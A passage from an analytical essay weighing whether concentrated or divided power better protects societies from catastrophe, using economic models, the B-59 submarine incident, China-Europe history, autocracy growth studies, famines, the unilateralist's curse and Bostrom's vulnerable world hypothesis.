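Greater volatility is especially dangerous if a society cannot easily recover after falling below some threshold. Sah's example is a country that loses its credit rating. Lenders charge it much more for years, it shelves unfinished projects, and its industry decays. If the threshold in the investment example is 70, a single manager drops below it half the time. Ten managers do so only if at least nine lose money, which has a probability of 11 in 1,024, or 1.1%. The two societies begin with the same average performance, but the centralised one falls below the threshold more often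 and then does worse for a long time.

By the same arithmetic, a single manager is sometimes safer. Suppose the society needs at least 140 to survive a war against a stronger neighbour. One manager reaches 140 half the time, and ten reach it only 1.1% of the time. Dividing authority makes an average result more likely, so it protects a society only if an average result is good enough.

Leaders also choose other leaders, which increases the volatility. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) assumes that good managers are better than bad ones at picking good successors. Managers in a decentralised system choose only their own successors, while the boss in a centralised system chooses everybody's. Suppose good managers pick a good successor 80% of the time and bad ones 40%. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good under either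 system. But with ten managers, the chance that all ten are bad at once is about 0.2% in the centralised system and 0.0017% in the decentralised one, because one bad boss can appoint bad managers to every post.

Sah considers two traditional arguments for concentrating authority. The first is that a single authority can coordinate everyone's plans and gain from working on a large scale. Soviet planners made this argument for collective farms. Sah replies that coordination takes time and that people garble information as they pass it on, so beyond some point coordination does more harm than good. He adds that even large gains from scale won't save a society once a bad ruler has pushed it below the threshold.

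The other argument is that a society with only a few rulers can choose them very carefully. The Chinese empire did this for about two thousand years with its examinations for officials, as did Britain with its colonial civil services. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the test, so success comes to depend more on coaching than on ability. More importantly, nobody can foresee which abilities a changing society will need, and a large and varied group of leaders is more likely to include somebody who has them.

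Sah's replies show that central control has limits, but he does not weigh its advantages against its disadvantages. In the ten-actor example, if it takes six errors to ruin everyone, a single ruler would have to be about 680 times less likely to err than each of the ten to be as safe as they are together. An examination is unlikely to identify anyone that reliable. But if one error is enough, a single ruler who is just as likely to err as each of the ten is much safer than the group.

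As evidence, Sah observes that most developing countries since the Second World War had highly centralised governments. A few of them, such as Singapore and South Korea, did extremely well, but most did badly. This fits his account, but he gives no statistics. Other economists have since tested the idea on country data.

Sah and Stiglitz argued in a 1985 paper that when a central authority delegates, the result is equivalent to real independence only if the centre has firmly committed itself not to interfere. Whoever has the right to intervene will also feel obliged to do so when things seem to go wrong, and will have to gather information in order to intervene. Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies within it relies on something like the idea that a central authority can get the benefits of divided power whenever it wants by delegating. But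 a singleton would find it hard to commit itself not to interfere, because nobody outside it could enforce the commitment.

### Duplicate agencies and slow coordination

The political scientist Martin Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, argues that giving two agencies the same job can make a government more reliable, though governments usually regard it as a waste of money. He begins with a flight on which the aeroplane's rudder developed a fault, but the pilot landed safely because he could steer with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thinks public administration needs spare capacity of this kind.

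Landau draws on the mathematician John von Neumann, who proved that enough duplication can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. As quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau answers the complaint that duplication is wasteful by saying that reliability grows geometrically while the number of parts grows only arithmetically. As with Ostrom's fishing authorities, if independent agencies each miss a danger 10% of the time, every extra agency costs about the same as the last but divides the remaining risk by ten. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) also quotes Landau's argument that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

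But duplication helps only against some kinds of failure. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*. A car with two independent brake circuits, either of which can stop it, is much less likely to lose its brakes altogether. But if each circuit also had a one-in-ten chance of locking the wheels when nobody had touched the pedal, the second circuit would raise the chance of a sudden stop from 10% to 19%. Similarly, a second agency that watches for epidemics reduces the risk of missing one, but a second agency that keeps live smallpox virus increases the risk of an outbreak, because either agency could cause one.

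People may also change their behaviour when they know someone else is doing the same job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work on duplication for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed. Suppose two inspectors would each miss 10% of faults working alone, and so should miss only 1% together. If each relaxes because the other is there and starts to miss 32%, together they will miss about 10%, so the government pays for a second inspector without getting any more protection.

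Divided authority can also be slow. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) simulates this with numbered agents that have to line up in order. In the centralised system, each agent reports its number to a coordinator, who puts the agent in the matching place. In the decentralised system, neighbours compare numbers and swap places if they seem to be in the wrong order. Agents sometimes report a random number by mistake.

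Under the coordinator, one false report can displace several agents. If agent 3 claims to be agent 5 and takes the fifth place, agent 5 has to go elsewhere, perhaps to the seventh place, which displaces agent 7. In the decentralised system, a mistake only makes two neighbours swap places. Veetil ran 10,000 simulations of each system at each error rate. On average, the decentralised system finished closer to the correct order, and its results varied less. But the coordinator finished in one step, while the neighbours needed many, and more as the line grew longer.

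This comparison is somewhat unfair to the coordinator, who asks each agent only once, while the neighbours have 1,000 steps to undo their mistakes. A coordinator who asked several times and used the most common answer would presumably do better, though more slowly. Still, Veetil plausibly concludes that decentralisation is better when people often misreport what they know, and central control is better when time is short. He suggests this may be why most cities have one fire department but many housing agencies.

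### The submarine B-59

The best-known story about a veto preventing a catastrophe comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo unknown to the US Navy. On 27 October, American warships hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The United States had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the Soviet captains later said they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), an American institute that publishes declassified documents.

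National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the usual version but says the details are controversial. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could fire the torpedo only with the consent of all three senior officers on board. He gave the order and one officer supported him, but Vasily Arkhipov refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface.

It is unclear whether this rule existed. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) states that the captain and the political officer could normally have launched the torpedo by themselves. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard B-59. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons, the three officers had only promised one another to fire if they all agreed. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if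 an American attack holed their submarine. As a physical safeguard, a designated officer on each submarine slept beside the torpedo and alone carried the keys needed to load it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different account, in which nobody voted. In an interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), he said that B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns and shining searchlights. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never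 reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Peace News suggests that both stories may be true, because two of B-59's officers remembered Savitsky calling for the torpedo once underwater and again on the surface. But neither they nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he avoided mentioning his own part in it. In 2022 the relevant Russian records were still secret.

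The B-59 incident is therefore weak evidence for formal veto rules. If Ketov was right, the submarine survived because a stairway was blocked and a second senior officer saw something the captain had missed. A veto is most useful when its holders have different information or temperaments. Three exhausted officers in the same overheated submarine, with no word from Moscow, might easily have made the same mistake.

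Requiring several officers to agree before firing a nuclear weapon makes firing less likely on their own submarine, but it doesn't restrain the other submarines. The historian Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis*, concludes that bad communications and faulty equipment may have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Suppose that three officers had to agree on each of the four submarines, and that each officer independently had an even chance of voting to fire. The chance of any one submarine firing would be one in eight, but the chance of at least one of the four firing would be about 41%, because each could fire without the consent of anyone on the other three.

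## What do history and country statistics show?

There has never been a world government to study, but single governments have ruled regions as large as western Europe, and single rulers have held nearly all the power in many countries. If concentrated power makes disasters worse, the histories of these places should show it.

### The Ming fleets and Columbus

Jared Diamond gives the best-known example in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors sent seven great fleets from China across the Indian Ocean, and some ships reached East Africa. The voyages ended after a court faction that opposed them won a power struggle. One government ruled all of China, so no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Diamond writes that one despot's decision in China "could and repeatedly did halt innovation". Columbus, however, could seek funding from more than one ruler. The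 king of Portugal refused to pay for his voyage, and the Spanish monarchs also refused at first but agreed in 1492.

Some of this is open to objection. The Ming fleets followed routes that merchants already knew, and their main purpose was to display the emperor's power, so their voyages were not equivalent to Columbus's. The voyages were also expensive, and spending the money on defence may have been sensible because China had a dangerous northern frontier. In 1449 the Mongols captured the emperor. The court's decision also did not end Chinese seafaring. The Ming had first banned private sea trade in 1371, before any of the fleets sailed, and smugglers evaded the ban on a large scale until the government relaxed it in 1567. Probably no European state in 1405 could have paid for such fleets.

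Having many rulers to ask helps a disastrous project find a backer as much as it helps a good one. Columbus needed only one ruler to say yes, and the conquests and epidemics that followed his voyage killed most of the people of the Americas.

Ending the fleets was at worst a missed opportunity for China, so it doesn't show whether the country's unity exposed its people to greater disasters.

### Taxes, armies and population collapses

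*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) compares western Europe with China proper, a farming region of about the same size south of the Great Wall. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years between AD 0 and 1800. After the fall of Rome, no empire held a large part of Europe for more than a few decades, and the number of European states rose from 37 in 600 to 114 in 1300.

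The argument begins with a simple model in which people live along a line and invaders may attack from one end or both. Invaders do less damage the farther inland they go. Each ruler chooses where to put the capital and how large an army to pay for, and the army gets weaker with distance from the capital. Rulers want to keep as much tax revenue as they can, but the people will overthrow a ruler who leaves too many of them undefended.

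Suppose a revolution breaks out if more than 30% of the people are undefended. An emperor with no rivals will defend only 70%. Two kings who share the same territory must also arm against each other, which is wasteful in peacetime. But when invaders come, the kings may protect 85% of the people, because their rivalry has made the armies larger than either king needed to prevent a revolution.

An emperor can also keep people content by cutting their taxes, which may be cheaper than defending them. Rival kings have less reason to do this, because their armies already protect enough people. So in the model, an empire has lower taxes and faster population growth in good times, but loses more people when its defences fail.

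The records fit both parts of this prediction. In 1750 the average tax per person was 58 grams of silver in Europe and about 12 in China. By 1780 the European figure was more than eight times the Chinese one. The average tax in 1750 equaled 27% of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6% in China.

China's population also rose and fell more sharply than Europe's. It shrank by roughly 30 million, or nearly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol invasions. It may have fallen by another quarter when the Yuan dynasty collapsed in the following century. After the fall of Rome, the Black Death was Europe's only continent-wide collapse. The two regions' populations fluctuated about equally before 400, when empires ruled both, and between 400 and 600, when neither was unified. The difference appeared only later, as China reunited and Europe did not.

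Ko and colleagues suspect that the collapses also held back China's economy. Before the industrial age, much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so a few years of war could destroy knowledge that a society had taken generations to acquire.

Chinese population figures are less reliable for periods of collapse, because a collapsing state stops counting people properly. Official records show the population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty broke up in the third century. The historical series that Ko and colleagues prefer puts the later figure at 23 million, so many of the missing people were alive but uncounted. The collapses are still easy to see in this more cautious series.

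It is harder to say how much of the difference unity explains. China lay beside the Eurasian steppe, whose horsemen were a greater danger than anything western Europe usually faced. The empire in the model also faces the more severe threat, so its larger losses come from both unity and that threat, and the population records don't show how much each contributed.

The Mongol invasions are an especially poor example of the danger of political unity, because China was divided when they began. The Jin dynasty held the north, the Song the south, and the smaller state of Western Xia the north-west. The Mongols conquered them one after another over about seventy years. The rebellion of the general An Lushan in the eighth century and the fall of the Ming in the seventeenth are better evidence, because in both cases a single empire broke down and the disaster spread across much of its territory.

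The model implies that unity is sometimes safer. When a severe threat comes from one direction, an empire can use the whole continent's revenue to meet it, while in a divided continent the state nearest the frontier has only part of that revenue. Ko and colleagues think this is why China kept reuniting. In their main estimates, each additional nomadic attack per decade is associated with a long-run increase of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the probability that China was unified. Division works better when moderate threats come from several directions, because an emperor then has to defend distant frontiers from one capital. The late Roman Empire and Charlemagne's successors both had this problem, the latter fighting Vikings, Magyars and Muslim raiders on different fronts.

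This history supports a narrower claim than Diamond's. Many separate states are a good defence against many separate dangers, but may be a poor one against a single danger too large for any of them to handle.

### Why Europe stayed divided, and what its wars cost

If geography helped divide Europe, it might also explain some of what historians credit to that division. Diamond thought mountains, forests and a jagged coastline had kept Europe from uniting. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous. Even in China proper, more than 33% of the land lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% in Europe. The political scientist Victoria Hui objected that neither Europe's division nor China's unification was inevitable, since China too was divided for long periods.

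*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) tested Diamond's idea with a simulation. It divided the map into small cells, with data on each cell's terrain, climate and farmland, and let states fight their neighbours and expand. Chance affected when wars broke out and who won them, so each run gave a different history. China usually unified sooner than Europe, even when the simulation included only terrain or only land quality. The difference disappeared only when the simulation included neither.

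The position of the mountains mattered more than their number. Europe's ranges separate several fertile regions of similar size, each able to support a strong state. China has one dominant fertile plain in the north, and whoever held it had the resources to conquer the rest. This answers Hoffman's objection, but Hui's partly holds, since geography affects how likely unification is without determining whether it happens.

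Europe's pluralism therefore did not depend on any ruler's willingness to preserve it, which made it hard to destroy. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues offer an account of why Europe stayed divided, but they warn that their results do not show that division made it rich.

This division also led to frequent wars in Europe. Ko and colleagues count two European wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with five in China. They call all such figures highly speculative, and most of the victims died of disease or hunger. They argue that war was constant in Europe but seldom brought down a whole society. Central Europe came close in the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, which by common estimates killed at least a fifth of the Holy Roman Empire's people.

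The comparison looks less favourable to Europe after 1750. China had another disaster in the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which killed at least 20 million people. But the First World War killed well over 10 million, and the Second World War killed tens of millions in Europe alone. Both began in Europe as wars between independent states. Hoffman argues that constant fighting had made Europeans unusually good at improving weapons and armies. If he is right, the competition that helped Europe resist invaders also made its own wars more destructive, and by 1945 the damage was no longer local.

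### Is autocracy a gamble?

The comparison of Europe with China concerns the number of governments. Most statistical studies instead compare democracies with autocracies, so they concern how power is divided within a country. A democratic world government might have many of the advantages that these studies find. But the studies do test Sah's conjecture that a society's performance is more volatile when fewer people govern it.

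Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates varied more among autocracies than among democracies. Growth and some government policies also varied more over time within autocracies. Both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing countries were more likely to be autocracies.

According to Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, Almeida and Ferreira found that the variance of growth is 4.5 times as great in dictatorships as in democracies. Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical distance from the average is about 2.1 times as great. If a typical democracy's growth is 2 percentage points above or below the average, a typical dictatorship's differs from it by more than 4 points.

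Economists have since repeated the comparison with statistical tests that a few extreme countries cannot distort. Long-term growth still varies more across autocracies than across democracies. This holds even without the richer countries, most of which are democracies with steady growth and might have produced the whole difference.

Autocracy seems to be a gamble in which bad outcomes are more likely than good ones. Rizio and Skali (2020) studied political leaders between 1858 and 2010. They found no more autocrats with unusually fast economic growth than chance would predict, but significantly more with unusually slow growth. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2024), in *Have autocrats governed for the long term?*, found that autocracy is a gamble for growth rates but not for wider development outcomes. On their measure of how far governments serve their people's long-term welfare, the share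 of democracies that reach any given standard is at least as large as the share of autocracies. They think that autocrats who achieve rapid growth probably do so in their own interest.

Autocracies also differ in how far one person controls them. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personal dictatorships, such as Mobutu's Zaire, from autocracies in which a party or other institution limits the leader, such as Singapore. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in institutional autocracies and 1.4% in personal ones. A country that grows one percentage point faster each year is 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. But growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so institutional limits on a leader seem to raise average growth without making it as steady as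 in a democracy.

### Are the rulers responsible?

If Sah is right about the cause of this volatility, growth should change when the ruler changes and stay fairly steady while one ruler remains in office. Easterly (2011) tested this in *Benevolent Autocrats*, a preliminary draft, using two lists of leaders and, for each list, a smaller sample of countries with complete records. The figures below are standard deviations of annual growth, in percentage points.

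| Sample | Autocracies: between leaders | Autocracies: within a leader's term | Democracies: between leaders | Democracies: within a leader's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 countries, 1858–2004 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 107 countries, 1952–1999 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 50 countries, 1960–2004 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 75 countries, 1962–1999 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

In three of the four samples, growth varied more during an autocrat's time in office than between autocrats. In democracies, it varied slightly more between leaders than during a leader's time in office.

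Luck also makes leaders look more different from one another than they are. When growth varies a lot from year to year, a ruler who holds office for only a few years may have high or low average growth by chance. Easterly simulated autocracies in which every leader was equally good. In the second sample, chance alone produced a standard deviation of 2.9 between leaders, almost as much as the 3.3 in the actual data. In the fourth, it produced 3.5, compared with 6.5 in the actual data, so leaders seem to have made a considerable difference in that sample.

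Leaders' deaths in office from natural causes or accidents provide the closest thing to an experiment, because their timing has little to do with the economy. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) found that growth changed significantly after such deaths in autocracies but not in democracies. A change of one standard deviation in leader quality altered growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Easterly points out that the effect may not last, since about two-thirds of a country's departure from average growth in Jones and Olken's data disappeared within the next five years. That is too short-lived to explain a case like Singapore, which grew 3 or 4 percentage points faster than the world average for decades.

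Autocrats account for some of the volatility, but less than Sah's argument suggests. Easterly prefers another explanation, that democracies are better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in export prices or a world recession. If he is right, divided power protects people more by helping a country cope with these shocks than by limiting the damage one bad ruler can do.

However, autocracy may have little to do with this volatility. Autocracies tend to be poor, to depend on exporting a few commodities, and to have civil wars and weak banks, all of which can make growth erratic. When Easterly accounted for such factors, the link between autocracy and volatility was no longer robust. But Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, used several methods meant to separate cause from coincidence and concluded that democracy does lower volatility.

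### Can anyone trust the figures?

All these studies rely on official statistics, and Knutsen's *Playing the long game* says that autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot easily fake. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%.

Exaggeration of this size could not produce the whole difference in variance. If every dictatorship multiplied its true growth rate by 1.35, the variance would rise by a factor of 1.35², or about 1.8. Correcting for this would lower the ratio of the variance in dictatorships to that in democracies from 4.5 to about 2.5.

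Other errors are harder to correct. Poor countries often have bad statistics even when nobody is lying, and random mistakes make growth look more variable than it was. Easterly notes that some of the most famous successes and failures, including Taiwan and Zaire, have data of the lowest grade. But a government that hides a disaster makes its growth look steadier. According to Econlib, the official figures of Communist countries left out much of the damage from disasters, and better data would probably make dictatorships look even more volatile.

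Death tolls are better evidence of catastrophe than growth rates. A country can have erratic growth for decades without being in danger of collapse, and it can report excellent growth while its people starve, as China did in 1958.

### Famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen claims that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argues that famines are fairly easy to prevent because they rarely threaten more than a tenth of the population. A government can usually stop one by creating paid work or distributing food. In a democracy, a free press alerts the government to the danger, and the need to win elections gives it a reason to act.

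The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, shows what happens without accountable rulers and a free press. The colonial government did not answer to Bengali voters, and wartime censorship kept much of the news from spreading. Relief increased after the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* evaded the censors and printed photographs of the dying. India has had many droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on that scale.

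Several cases are hard to reconcile with Sen's claim. Bangladesh had an elected government during its 1974 famine, which killed between 27,000 and 1.5 million people, depending on the estimate. Sudan also had one in 1988, when war and hunger killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. Critics also mention smaller food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders reply that these were not functioning democracies, or that the crises were not really famines. These replies have some truth, but if a famine is enough to show that a democracy isn't functioning, no evidence could count against the claim. A safer claim is that large famines are much rarer in democracies.

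Elections protect people only if the government needs their votes. Britain had a parliament and a free press during the Irish famine of the 1840s, when about a million people died. Newspapers reported the famine in detail, but few of the starving could vote.

Hunger also kills people when there is no famine. Jean Drèze and Sen (1989) compared ordinary death rates in democratic India and Communist China, and calculated that India's higher rate meant as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China's great famine had caused in total. Democracy helped Indians notice sudden starvation but did much less to reduce slow malnutrition, which seldom made the news.

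### The Great Leap Forward

China's great famine of 1959 to 1961 is the clearest case of concentrated power turning a policy mistake into a catastrophe. Mao's government had forced peasants into huge communes and sent many of them to make steel or dig canals. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million, and it took grain from the villages based on such reports.

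Estimates of the death toll from China's Great Leap Forward mostly range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. The estimates differ partly because many deaths went unrecorded, and partly because demographers disagree about how many people would have died in normal years.

By 1959 the people in China best placed to give a warning had good reason to keep quiet. In 1957 the Communist Party had punished about half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticisms it had invited. In July 1959, at a meeting of Party leaders in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao had already begun to moderate some of the policies, but he took the letter as an attack. He circulated it, dismissed Peng, and launched a campaign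 against others who might agree with him. Officials went back to reporting success and collecting grain. Most of the famine deaths came afterwards. The official death rate, which is certainly too low, rose from 11 per thousand in 1957 to 25 per thousand in 1960.

Blattman and colleagues describe how dictators lose information they need for their own survival because people who fear them tell them what they want to hear. Mao's colleagues knew that something was wrong, and at least one of them said so. Their disagreement had no effect because nobody had the power to act on it without Mao.

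Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, give an explanation that depends less on fear. They found that the countryside kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if it had been shared equally. They also found that death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, which was not true in normal years. They trace both facts to how the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance based on the expected harvest, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest turned out differently.

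An example shows how this can starve the best farmers. Suppose people everywhere need 50 units of grain each. The government expects harvests of 80 per person in one region and 120 in another, so it sets quotas of 20 and 60 to leave 60 per person in both. Both harvests then fall 20% short of the forecast, at 64 and 96. After the government takes its quotas, the poorer region has 44 per person left and the richer one only 36. Together the two regions grow 80 units per person, far more than they need, but people starve in both, and more starve in the region with the better harvest.

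A government of honest officials could make the same mistake if news of the harvest reached it too slowly. Meng, Qian and Yared think this inflexible system caused a substantial share of the deaths. If farmers had owned their grain, a bad forecast in the capital would have done much less harm, because they could have eaten some of the crop before selling the rest. Free speech would not have been enough unless someone in the villages also had the authority to keep the grain.

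China exported about four million tonnes of grain in 1959, while its people were starving, and the government concealed the famine from foreigners. Help from abroad came late, in 1961, when the government began to buy large amounts of wheat from Canada and Australia. If a world government had imposed the same policy on all farmers, it would have had nobody to buy from.

### The limits of this evidence

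Nobody assigns governments to countries at random, which weakens all these comparisons. Wars, poverty and geography influence both how a country is governed and how often it suffers disasters. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but not for the rest. They can hardly adjust at all when comparing Europe with China, because there are only two cases. A historian could make either region look safer by choosing which dates and disasters to count.

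The losses were also national or regional, and survivors rebuilt. China's official population was higher at the end of 1962 than at the end of 1959. The famine was terrible, but it was not an irreversible catastrophe, and studying its causes may not help us much in understanding what would cause one. Governments can also learn from one drought how to prevent famine in the next, which would be impossible after human extinction.

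A civilisation that studies its past will never find its own extinction there, however dangerous that past was, because only surviving civilisations can look back. Observers will therefore tend to underestimate the risk of any disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow".

Even without this effect, eight decades of survival would be weak evidence that a divided world can go on surviving with nuclear weapons. Independent states have held these weapons for most of the period since 1945 without destroying civilisation. But if the chance of a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation had been 3.6% every year, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026.

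## What if one actor is enough to cause the catastrophe?

The world has survived eight decades of nuclear weapons partly because very few people can make one. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. If thousands of independent groups could build a bomb, their independence would not protect the world, because each could use it without asking the others. As with the ten actors, a single error would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

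### When everyone means well

Even a well-meaning actor can make such an error. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who can each do something that affects everybody, and who all care only about the common good. In one of their examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead. The average global temperature then drops by almost 1°C.

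Suppose the true value of an act is $V^*$, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Nobody knows $V^*$. Each of $N$ actors makes an estimate, which equals $V^*$ plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful, an actor goes ahead only when the error is greater than $-V^*$. The probability of this is $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is no greater than $x$. Nothing happens only if all $N$ actors refrain, so the probability that somebody acts is

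$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

Suppose an act is worth −1, and five actors judge its value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the act to be good. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If they decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make this mistake, and the chance would be about 3%.

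A harmful act becomes more likely as more well-meaning actors are each able to do it alone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. In this example, the chance rises to 82% with ten actors and 97% with twenty. If the act is much worse, worth −3, a single actor would do it in only about one in 740 cases, but at least one of a thousand actors would do it 74% of the time.

Each actor in this model is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, and none is reckless, but the most hopeful actor decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil field and their estimates of its value are right on average, the winner has probably overestimated it and paid too much.

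The curse also gets worse as people disagree more. If the five actors' errors had a standard deviation of one half, so that their estimates were closer together, the chance that somebody acts would fall from 58% to 11%. Varied opinions help a group that has to decide together, because the errors partly cancel out, but when anyone can act alone, they make it more likely that somebody is wrong enough to go ahead.

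A veto rule causes the opposite error, because the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone. The table shows what the same five actors would do under three rules, if a good act is worth +1.

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as also working in reverse, when any one actor can block an action. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he has to stay. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can similarly block a resolution, though their vetoes often reflect national interests as well as honest disagreement about the common good.

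Careful actors can reduce the curse even if they never communicate. People who are thinking of acting alone should ask why nobody else has done so already, and go ahead only if they estimate the act's value to be well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acts whose true values average zero and vary as widely as the actors' errors. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. For four actors and an act worth −1, this cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50%, when each acts on any positive estimate, to 9%. It also makes them miss some good acts, since the chance that anyone performs an act worth +1 falls from 99.9% to 94%.

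The actors could also hold a vote and accept the result, while those who lost continued to argue against it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." It keeps most of what Mill wanted from open criticism. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines. But the microbiologists knew who their colleagues were and could talk to them. A vote among five countries against cooling the planet would not stop a country that intended to go ahead whatever the result.

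One objection is that much human progress began with people who ignored what everyone else thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if everyone in the past had deferred to the group. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds many more examples, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery.

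Some of these examples don't fit the model, because Tubman and the slaveholders did not share an idea of the common good. Even if bold acts have usually turned out well, that is little reassurance about the few that nobody can undo. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or so rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants have been destroying farmland ever since. One of the reply's readers makes the same point about newer technologies, whose effects are more often global and permanent.

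### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. They have drawn a great many balls so far and none was black, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

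As an example of a black ball, he imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose Szilard had realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Before long any bright science student could work it out. Hundreds of people might then destroy a city each, for revenge, for ransom or to see what would happen.

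Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The present world is in this condition, which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
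- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems, especially when countries think their vital security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A few people have such destructive motives, so the risk depends heavily on how many people have the means. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon that could end civilisation. If 10,000 people are able to make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1%. If ten million can, the chance is about 63%, even though the share of people willing to use it is the same.

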